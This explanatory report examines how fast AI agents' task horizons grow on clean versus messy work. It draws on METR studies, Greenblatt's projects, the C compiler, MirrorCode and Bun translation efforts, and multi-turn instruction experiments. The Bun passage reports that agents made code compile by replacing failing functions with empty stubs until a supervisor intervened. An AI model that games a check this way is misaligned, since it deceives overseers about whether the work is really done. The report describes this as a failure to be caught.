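If *k* is 1, agents improve at the same rate on projects and clean tasks, and their performance on the two differs only in level, however large the gap. If *k* is one half, the length of projects they can complete doubles every 7.2 months, while the length of clean tasks doubles every 3.6 months.

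Amodei bases his case for strong transfer on the history of pretraining. He recalls that early language models trained on narrow collections of text did poorly on other kinds of text, and that general ability appeared when developers trained on a broad sample of the internet. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to programming to many other tasks, and that models already show "substantial generalization" from checkable to uncheckable work. His remaining doubt about the next ten years concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

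Greenblatt describes how developers could prepare agents for jobs by training them in a huge variety of unfamiliar situations, each with its own objective, limited resources and serious consequences for mistakes. An agent that did well in all of them would have learned how to work out what is going on, and could use that skill at a chip factory that never appeared in its training. Greenblatt also finds it hard to name a field where models haven't improved a great deal since GPT-4, even among fields where the work is difficult to check.

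Patel and Greenblatt agree that the strength of this transfer is an empirical question. The improvement since GPT-4 is good evidence that *k* is well above zero. But a *k* of one half would also have produced large improvements everywhere, so we can't infer from the improvement whether *k* is close to 1.

Impressions of slow progress are also weak evidence. A researcher asked 12 models from three years of releases to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper, giving each model three attempts, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong in 2026. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit a picture shows by revealing a few pixels to a judge. Almost every attempt to reproduce it correctly failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to arrive all at once. But the researcher had also listed 14 requirements for a correct version, and by that count the models had been improving since GPT-3.5.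 Somebody who tries each new model on a difficult job and checks only whether it succeeds could miss years of progress.

In 2023, the attempts were so poor that an automatic checker could barely have told the better ones from the worse, so the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Some work that seems impossible to score today may become scorable once agents can do it moderately well. However, this is one programming task with a published description of the right answer, and most clinics can't supply a list of 14 requirements.

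Developers can also build simulations that provide the missing practice. *Continual Learning Exam*, which is offered for training as well as testing, already contains 19 simulated office applications and a model that grades work against 16,125 criteria written by people. A simulated clinic could run thousands of times a day, with other models playing the receptionists and new rules introduced in the third simulated week. But a designer or another model would have to invent everything in the simulation, including details such as what ZZ means.

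Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so agents have to keep learning from the world itself. Patel also doubts that anyone can simulate running a business or negotiating a trade deal. Greenblatt answers that training environments don't need to match the real world closely. He believes that today's environments already look quite different from real use, and that what models learn in them transfers well enough to cover most of the difference.

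The last objection is that horizons may not keep a fixed doubling time. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake every four hours of work (measured in human time), and any mistake it fails to catch ruins the project. If it catches 90% of them, it misses one every 40 hours on average, and its 50% horizon is about 28 hours. Catching 92%, 94%, 96% and 98% would give horizons of about 35, 46, 69 and 139 hours, and at 100% there would be no limit. Steady progress in catching mistakes would therefore make horizons grow faster and faster. Greenblatt believes this acceleration has already begun for programming that is easy to verify.

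The same could happen later on real projects, as agents get better at noticing that they have misunderstood a customer. The ratio between the two horizons would grow for a few years and then shrink, so the difference in their growth rates measured in 2026 would be a poor predictor of the difference in 2030. How far the ratio shrinks depends partly on how many of a project's steps are irreversible.

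## How can agents finish months of programming but struggle with ordinary projects?

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tried to get AI agents to do large amounts of work with little supervision. On two huge programming projects, they completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He used the same setup to automate small AI safety research projects, where the agents completed fairly straightforward work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Poor judgment was the main obstacle in the research projects. The same setup got much further on programming than on research, so length alone probably isn't what stops agents.

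### Greenblatt's two projects

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimates that each programming project would take people 3 to 30 years. By his figures, the agents did between 1% and a third of a project. He chose not to identify the projects, so nobody else can check these estimates or inspect the code.

Greenblatt himself wrote the scaffold, which mostly splits a large task among separate agents. He also spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, which measurements to use and what infrastructure to build on, and he reused much of this guidance for other tasks. After that, he stepped in only to remind the agents which measurements mattered most, tell them to keep going, and have them clean up their code, which he had already asked for in his instructions.

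In one project, the agents' program matched or nearly matched a large, commercial-style closed-source program in some respects but fell short in others, and it had bugs and missing features. The second project seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. The code was low quality, though Greenblatt has since found ways to make it mostly acceptable. The agents often set poor priorities and tended to consider themselves finished before trying any serious improvements. Greenblatt thinks 15 minutes of human advice a day would have helped a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project, but the agents were not very good at using advice.

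These mistakes wasted time but weren't fatal, because failing tests usually exposed them eventually. Several agents could also write tests independently, so one agent's misunderstanding was less likely to ruin the whole project.

The same setup did much worse on an AI research task, although it was also cheap and easy to verify. Greenblatt asked the agents to improve something that people had already optimized heavily. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They had few good ideas, chose badly among their ideas, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

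### Horizons of years at 50% and days at 90%

Greenblatt explains this difference by sorting tasks according to how easy they are to verify and whether they require new ideas, meaning ideas that aren't already on the internet. That gives three classes:

- Easily verified tasks that need no new ideas, such as copying an existing program or writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment.
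- Easily verified tasks in general, including those that do need new ideas, such as the optimization task.
- Tasks that are hard to verify, because checking them requires judgment or expensive experiments. He puts most machine-learning research at AI companies here or close to it.

For the first class, he estimated that the 50% time horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years if the agents could spend about as much as a person would cost. He expected it to reach years or decades by the end of 2026. But he expected the 90% horizon to be "more like hours or days than months".

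METR's formula shows how unusual it is for an agent to finish months of programming but struggle with ordinary projects. Suppose the agent's 50% horizon is two working years (4,000 hours) and its 90% horizon is two working days (16 hours). The slope β is then about 0.4, half or less of what METR found for the models in its 2025 paper. With a slope of 1, the 90% horizon would be about 11 weeks. With a slope of 0.4, making a task 250 times longer lowers the chance of success only from 90% to 50%, so length is a poor guide to whether the agent will complete a task. For example, it might copy a program that took two years to write but fail at a three-day job that needs one good idea.

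Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has also looked at work that depends on new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, citing early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

Greenblatt thinks a better scaffold than METR's would make a moderately big difference on METR's own tasks, but that most of the gap comes from the tasks themselves. The ones that agents still fail are harder to check and harder to solve by repeated small improvements.

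### A compiler, a copied program and a translation

Three projects from 2026 have much fuller public records. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must copy a whole program without seeing its source code. One of the 25 target programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

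| | C compiler | gotree | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who specified the work | Carlini, in outline. The C language and an existing compiler, GCC, supplied the details. | The authors of the original program, through its behavior and documentation | Bun's programmers, through the existing code. Sumner and an agent wrote translation rules. |
| What served as the test | Public test suites, real programs to compile, comparison with GCC | 2,001 tests requiring exactly the original's output, some of them hidden from the agent | Bun's own test suite, with about a million checks |
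| What people did during the work | Improved the tests and feedback | Nothing | Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and had their procedures changed |
| Estimated human time | None given | 2 to 17 weeks | Three engineers for a year |
| Agents' time and cost | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | 14 hours, $251 | 11 days, about $165,000 |

The compiler is about 100,000 lines long, can build Linux for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program. The Opus 4.6 version still isn't a replacement for GCC. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimizations switched off.

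InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), is fair. Carlini left the programming to the agents, but put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When new features began to break old ones near the end, for example, he added a system that checked every change against the existing code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the project to FastRender, a browser that the company Cursor had built with agents.

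MirrorCode is better evidence of what agents can do alone, because nobody helps them during a run. One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the best model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of it, and every model failed the most complex tasks. The scoring is so strict that the best copies of gotree don't officially count as solutions, because they failed one of the 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for editing dates. Some of the agents' success may come from memory, since the original programs are public and were probably in the training data. But agents succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed on some that did, so Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the results.

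The Bun project was the largest of the three and had the most human involvement. Before it began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with an agent how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and then tried the procedure on three files. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. Two minutes into the full run, the agents were undoing one another's work. Later, when their task was to make the code compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions. If nobody had been watching, the agents might have spent much longer getting code to compile without translating the program.

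Bun's programmers have since found and fixed 19 bugs that the translation introduced. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, and Anthropic's Claude Code has used it since June. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner and Carlini, so two of these three accounts come from the company that sells the model. However, anyone can download and test the results.

In all three projects, somebody had already decided what to build, which was the hardest question in the clinic project. The new Bun had to behave like the old Bun, and the copy of gotree had to behave like gotree. The compiler had GCC as a reference, along with decades of tests written for other compilers. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Lattner concluded that AI is automating implementation, which makes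 design and stewardship more important.

Passing tests is also a poor guide to the quality of the design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two success rates on this programming benchmark from the company Snorkel. The "tasteful" rate includes design preferences and a judge's score for taste, while the basic rate ignores them. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate of the four models listed, 56.8%, but the lowest tasteful rate, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a basic rate of 46.5% and a tasteful rate of 29.1%.

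Agents also don't reliably complete much smaller jobs inside companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test of changes to private company code, such as corrections to billing or tax calculations, that must follow each company's own rules. The best system, Claude Code with Fable 5.1, completed 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so a different selection could easily change that figure. The comparison with Bun is also unfair to the Real-SWE agents, because the Bun agents had a supervisor and 11 days to correct their mistakes.

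### Can strangers do the work in shifts?

One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that the agents' horizons were really so long and suggested measuring a task differently. Suppose a company can hire any number of skilled people, but each may work on the project for only *T* hours before a stranger takes over. The measure would be the smallest *T* at which the project still gets finished.

Copying a program might take one engineer a year but need a *T* of only a few days, because each newcomer can fix one failing test and leave. The reader expected a team working this way to make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and to leave code that was hard to maintain. Agents' copies seem to have roughly the same faults. Searching for security holes also divides well, because different people can look in different places.

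Greenblatt largely accepted this. He thought it reasonably likely that the agents' horizon would be only a few days by this measure. He suggested capping the total labor at about 100 times the normal amount, since otherwise a task would count as divisible even if dividing it were extremely wasteful. But he pointed out that even with a horizon this short, agents might speed up AI research considerably if they could do the work of a team whose members each stay for a week. Agents may even become better than people at working in shifts, because they absorb written notes quickly.

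The figures for the three projects fit this explanation well. Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours, which is about four hours for each of the 1,448 files to translate in Bun. The compiler's 100,000 lines came from nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 50 lines per session, and each session started with no memory of the earlier ones. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree works out to 2 to 17 hours per command. Some pieces were much harder than these averages, but most of the work could consist of jobs that take a person a day or two at most.

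Some of the faults also look like mistakes made by people who didn't know the whole program. The original Bun could keep track of 8.4 million long filenames. An agent translating that part used a temporary value and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the right one. The temporary value stayed, which lowered the limit to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. Bun's million checks didn't catch the mistake.

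Dividing the work took some effort, though. Sumner first had agents trace how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and record the answers in a table. An agent could then look up these facts and translate one file without knowing the whole program. Whether agents unfamiliar with a project can do a job therefore depends partly on what someone has written down for them.

### Separating division from verification

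Carlini's account includes something close to an experiment. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which Carlini calls "one giant task". All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. He got them working in parallel again by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

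This episode fits both explanations. It seems to support the idea that agents need divisible work, because they already had a clear test of success (whether the kernel worked) but were all fixing the same bug. However, they could fix the bugs even before Carlini's change, and a single agent working through them in order might have succeeded, only more slowly. His solution also improved verification, because the agents could now see roughly where the fault was.

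MirrorCode seems to be evidence against the need to divide the work, because it uses a single agent. Epoch AI also points out that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program without seeing the original code. However, when the agent's context window fills up, the scaffold replaces the earlier text with a summary. By the end of a 19-day run, the agent is relying on the code and a short record of its earlier work, much like a newcomer who has inherited the project with a page of notes.

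It would help to test agents on tasks that are easy to verify but hard to divide, or the reverse. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| | Easy to divide | Hard to divide |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to verify** | Copying a program with 40 separate commands | Halving the size of a program whose parts all depend on one another |
| **Hard to verify** | Writing advice for beginners in 200 unrelated hobbies | The clinic's appointment system |

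Both explanations predict that agents will succeed in the top left and struggle in the bottom right, and most of the evidence so far comes from those two corners. Agents should also do well at shrinking the program if verification matters most, or at writing the advice if division matters most.

The compiler project gives weak evidence about the top right. To start Linux on some processors, a compiler has to produce a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes, but the agents' version was more than 60. File size is easy to check, yet Opus 4.6 couldn't solve the problem, and the finished compiler uses GCC for that step. Greenblatt's optimization task was also easy to verify, and it went badly too. Both cases suggest that easy verification isn't enough. They don't show that the agents failed because the work was hard to divide, since both tasks may simply have been harder than the rest.

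A better experiment would run the same agent several times on the same MirrorCode programs, erasing everything except its code and notes at regular intervals and changing the interval between runs. If the agent did as well with hourly erasures as with weekly ones, those programs wouldn't require an understanding that builds up over time. To measure the effect of verification, the experimenters could keep the interval the same and remove the example tests.

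Meta's ProgramBench, from May 2026, already does something like the second part. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the benchmark asks agents to copy 200 programs without access to the original projects' tests. Agents get the documentation and can run the original program, and four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions running it to learn how it behaved. But ProgramBench also stops agents after six hours or a thousand steps, so comparing its results with MirrorCode's wouldn't isolate the effect of the tests.

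The answer would matter to anyone who wants agents to take on the clinic project. If the main obstacle is verification, agents would benefit most from more of the receptionists' time. If it is dividing the work, somebody should first write down what the staff know, so that an agent starting in week five can find it.

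## Do agents do worse on messier tasks, and is the gap closing?

METR ran the first direct test of this in its 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real work harder than their own tasks and to matter for AI agents. They marked each factor as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, the ones that take a person a minute or more. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has. The table lists the factors in plain words and how the clinic project would probably score.

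| Messiness factor | Does the clinic project have it? |
|---|---|
| The task comes from real life | Yes |
| Some resource is limited | Yes, the receptionists' time |
| Nobody can easily reset the situation and start again | Yes |
| Some mistakes are irreversible | Yes, such as texting 9,000 patients the wrong date |
| The environment changes by itself | Yes, the consent rule |
| It is hard to tell what would have happened otherwise | Yes, because of the flu season |
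| Scoring is not purely automatic | Yes |
| The solution has to work in cases nobody mentioned | Yes, the group sessions |
| Nobody spells out how the work will be scored | Yes |
| The agent gets no means of checking its work | Yes, for most of what matters |
| The agent has to seek out information | Yes, the ZZ prefix |
| The task needs coordination in real time | Yes, on launch day |
| Somebody exploits weak moves | No |
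| The situation is novel | No |
| The agent has to modify itself | No |
| The agent has to improve its own abilities | No |

That makes 12 out of 16. METR's tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

### What messiness costs

Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Kwa and colleagues compared agents' average success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length, and found that each additional messiness factor lowered success by about 8 percentage points.

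METR's time-horizon formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. With a slope β of 1, making a task about 1.4 times longer lowers an agent's chance of success from 50% to 42%, about the same drop as adding one messiness factor. The clinic project has about nine more factors than an average METR task. If their effects multiply, it would be as hard as a METR task about 20 times its length (1.4 to the ninth power). With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, agents would manage such projects about 16 months after they managed METR tasks of the same length.

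This extrapolates well beyond the data, since no METR task had anything like 12 factors. The factors probably don't all matter equally. The 8-point figure is also an average over models, including some so weak or so strong for a given task that messiness could hardly change the result. The effect is probably larger for an agent working on tasks close to its own time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues also read the records of 63 failed attempts, 31 by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, which came out about a year later. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that had already failed (12 attempts). o1 did this only twice, but it gave up too early 16 times. o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had given them, both of which are normal at the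 clinic.

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, Witkin argues that METR emphasized the wrong result. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline because METR itself regards messier tasks as closer to real engineering work. This is a reasonable complaint about how people read the chart, but the success rate on half of a suite also depends on how long those tasks are, so the comparison between tasks of equal length is more informative. The 30% figure is also already dated, since the best model in the paper had a horizon of under two hours.

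### Similar trends on messier and cleaner tasks

Agents improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. In 2025, messiness seemed to lower agents' performance, but there was no evidence that it slowed their rate of improvement, which matters more for forecasts.

However, this test could easily have missed a growth gap large enough to transform the forecast for the clinic. Suppose that horizons take twice as long to double on projects with 12 messiness factors as on tasks with none, and that each factor reduces the growth rate by the same amount. If the less messy half of METR's tasks averaged 2 factors and the messier half 4.4, which would fit the overall average of 3.2, their doubling times would differ by only about 12%, while METR's confidence interval for the doubling time on its whole suite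 extended about 19% in either direction.

Kwa and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion. They found little evidence of slower trends on somewhat more realistic tasks, but did not rule out meaningfully slower trends on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *the length of horizons*, someone asked whether the paper's extra experiments should change how far people trust the overall trend. One reader said no, writing that it was good that METR had included the experiments but that they didn't really address the post's concerns.

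Another of those experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to large open-source programs such as Django. Its designers kept only repairs that were well specified and could be checked automatically. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Taken at face value, these figures mean that agents were improving about twice as fast on the more realistic work.

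Kwa and colleagues suspect that the human times explain the difference. The times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for a maintainer who already knows the code, and they may understate an outsider's time by a larger factor on easy repairs than on hard ones. When METR timed both groups on its own code, outsiders needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes, whatever the size of the job. If outsiders always needed 80 extra minutes, a repair that takes a maintainer 15 minutes would take an outsider 95, and one that takes a maintainer 240 minutes would take an outsider 320. An agent's horizon that grew from the first repair to the second would have doubled four times in maintainers' time, but fewer than two times in outsiders' time. Two studies can therefore report very different doubling times for the same agents just because they timed different people.

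Witkin expects better human times to change the trend in the opposite direction. METR's paid testers often worked outside their specialty, and he suspects that this made them especially slow on the long tasks. If so, using specialists would reduce the times for long tasks more than for short ones, and the doubling time would be longer. The SWE-bench result is some evidence against this, since maintainers are specialists. Witkin also quotes METR as saying that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This is also some evidence against his view, because it inflates the times for short tasks more than for long ones. It may also partly explain why Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

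Witkin has other objections to the human times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest, so most earned more by working slowly. Witkin also checked 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the suite and found that 11 had solutions on the public internet, where models could have learned them.

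The sampling problem is real, but its measurable part seems smaller than Witkin expected. He thought proper confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous, but when ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which suggests METR had been understating them in this respect. Calculations like these can't correct for timing an unrepresentative group of people.

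METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. In its FAQ, it lists the "cleaner" nature of its tasks as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR still defends the trend, partly by pointing to similar growth on messier tasks.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR has separately studied one of the 16 factors, automatic scoring. In August 2025, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time. Reviewers also judged whether a maintainer could merge the code (add it to the official version of the program) without changing it. None of the code they reviewed met that standard.

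Much of the code worked, but it often came with too few tests of its own, poor documentation or formatting that broke the project's rules, and some of it was badly written. These faults matter to maintainers, who have to understand and change the code for years. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed the tests, on tasks that took people a little over an hour on average. A passing solution could therefore still save a good deal of time if somebody reviewed it.

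The study had too few tasks to measure the level gap precisely. A result of zero on so few tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in six. If every task had been of average length (about 78 minutes) and the slope β were 1, the agent's horizon would have been about 48 minutes by the tests and at most 16 minutes by the reviewers' standard, a gap of at least a factor of three.

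METR's larger follow-up, published in March 2026, is more useful because it covered several generations of models. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 solutions written by AI agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject code written by people. Success rates were about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

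The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This hints at a growth gap, although METR considers it much shakier than the difference in level. Two measures with the same doubling time can also rise by different numbers of percentage points. With a slope of 1, one doubling of the horizon raises success from 50% to 67%, but from 20% to only 33%.

METR also cautions that the agents had only one try, whereas a human programmer whose code is rejected uses the reviewer's comments to improve it. An agent that could do the same might make up much of the difference, so these results don't establish a fundamental limit on what agents can do. They do suggest that code that passes its tests often still needs someone's attention, and a six-week project would require that attention many times.

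### How horizons differ between fields

In a July 2025 study of other fields, METR applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months, much like those on METR's own software tasks.

Driving was the main exception. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. This is the clearest difference between fields that METR found in growth rates, and driving is also a messy task, with a changing environment and mistakes that can be irreversible. But a car's software is not a language model with tools, and its developers face different limits on data and computing power. Driving therefore shows that growth rates can differ between fields, but it is little evidence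 of whether agents will improve at a different rate at the clinic.

The similar growth in other domains is also weaker evidence than it looks. Mathematics contests and science questions were suitable as benchmarks because they have known answers, so they extend METR's finding to new subjects but not to much messier work.

Epoch AI argued for caution in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, a 2025 essay written when the best horizon was about an hour. It asked why people still write their own emails if AI could do most hour-long tasks. Its first answer was that horizons depend heavily on the field. In chess, the same method would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, but those horizons would not have indicated how well computers could do office work.

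The second answer is reliability. Extending METR's fitted curve to a 99% success rate would have cut the one-hour horizon to less than a minute. The essay acknowledges that people fail too, and METR's human testers completed only about half of the one-hour tasks. But many of those failures happened because the tester lacked the expertise, got bored or moved on to a task that paid better.

The third answer is that real tasks come bundled with other tasks and with knowledge the AI doesn't have. Answering an email about a job takes a few minutes, but the AI doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job or when she is free to talk. To follow up on last week's conversation about a project, it would need to know what people said, which might require recording conversations and dealing with the resulting privacy problems. The AI may already write well enough, so improving its writing would not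 help much.

This bundling could make the gap shrink suddenly in some places. If an agent fails only because it can't see someone's calendar, connecting the calendar fixes the problem in an afternoon. Other kinds of missing context would take years of reorganization to supply. Neither change would necessarily follow the trend in model capabilities. Epoch AI still regarded METR's exponential trend as real evidence about software-like tasks, and suggested paying more attention to the doubling time than to the current horizon.

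### Testing judgment directly

METR could keep adding harder tasks to its suite, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that this would leave a deeper problem unsolved, because much human work is not as well defined or as easy to verify as those tasks.

In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents were significantly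 weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or a good model of an adversary.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks meant to test judgment in AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own work, and METR's staff judged the designs. This is a sensible task because the judges know the field and could use a good answer in their work. It is also much closer to the clinic project than debugging is, because a design can be coherent and carefully written and still measure something nobody needs to know.

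According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports the same two findings, but under a summary line claiming that no model cleared the bar. Both findings can be true if an evaluation could clear the bar without being worth using in practice, but neither account explains what the bar was. The ratings are METR's own words, while "not useful" is a journalist's paraphrase, so the ratings probably deserve more weight. On that reading, the best models were close to an acceptable standard in November 2026 but had not produced anything METR would adopt.

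In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test that METR (2026) had already used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release. The test comes from a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Raters have to decide which arguments are good before a program can score anything, so the result depends partly on how much they agree. The press accounts give no scores for either group, so it is unclear how far behind the models were.

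Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. The results support the view that agents do worse on messier tasks. Models that can finish a week's worth of well-specified programming did worse than people at judging arguments, and their work designing tests was borderline at best.

The ratings are much weaker evidence about growth. Moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" in a year is real progress on a task that no program can score. Over a similar period, horizons on clean tasks grew about tenfold. But nobody knows how many doublings separate the two ratings, so the improvement might have been as fast as on clean tasks or several times slower. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and says such tasks are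 "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues more confidently that the gap is widening. The evidence is OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performs on their own employees' work, including the messy work that benchmarks tend to leave out.

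## Can agents cope with vague instructions and changing requirements?

Records of everyday company work mix many kinds of messiness, so they can't show which kinds cause the trouble. Experiments can vary one kind at a time, and researchers have done this with two that are common in the clinic project, incomplete instructions and requirements that change after work has begun. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, describes tasks by their "openness", meaning how much an agent has to discover while working because nobody specified it beforehand. The clinic project is very open, unlike most benchmark tasks.

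### Noticing, asking and revising

Working from a vague instruction takes several abilities, and an agent could be good at one and poor at another.

The agent has to notice when its instructions leave something out. Suppose the clinic's manager writes, "Text every patient the day before the appointment." That sounds complete, but it doesn't say whether to text on a Sunday for Monday appointments, or how to reach patients who have only a landline. An agent that overlooks these gaps will still produce a program that runs.

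Once an agent notices that an instruction is unclear, it has to choose between asking and guessing. If a question takes five minutes of a receptionist's time and a wrong guess would take four hours to fix, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong (5 minutes divided by 240). If a wrong guess would take only six minutes to fix, the agent should ask only when that chance is above 83%.

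Revising finished work takes yet another skill. Suppose the clinic decides in week four that appointments can last from 10 to 40 minutes instead of 15. The booking screen is quick to change, but the agent also has to revise the timetable and the monthly report, which are both built around 15-minute appointments, and several hundred bookings that patients have already made.

### One task, whole or in pieces

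*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same tasks with the full instruction given either in a single message or spread over several. In the second version, another model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message.

One task asks how long a boy needs to make enough snowballs for a fight. The first four messages may establish that he makes 20 an hour and wants 60, which suggests three hours. The fifth message adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three" has to correct its answer.

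The experiment used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases, solving arithmetic problems and writing summaries. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models from eight developers ten times on each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. A model could attempt an answer after any message, and the conversation ended once it answered correctly, so it was not penalized for waiting for more information.

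Every model did worse when the instruction was split across several messages, losing an average of 39% of its single-message score. Rewording accounted for little of the loss, because models kept 95% of their score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message. In a smaller test with two of the models, splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on a task got only 16% worse on average, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Models tended to offer a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and keep building on that answer even after new information contradicted it. In trial runs, they often asked about the missing details, so they could at least sometimes tell that the instruction was incomplete. The two models that reason at length before answering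 lost about as much as the others. Their answers were a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the instructions. These are the average scores out of 100 on four of the six kinds of task.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
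| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, with the earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

A final message repeating all the information a model needed recovered only about half of the loss. A model given the same list without the earlier conversation did much better.

The models in this experiment were chatbots working on short tasks, without tools to test their answers. An agent at the clinic could at least run its program and see some of its mistakes, but it wouldn't learn from this that patients with landlines never got a reminder.

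### Newer models lose less, but they still lose

When Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved the most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. Ease of scoring can't fully explain why Python improved most, since arithmetic and database queries are also easy to score.

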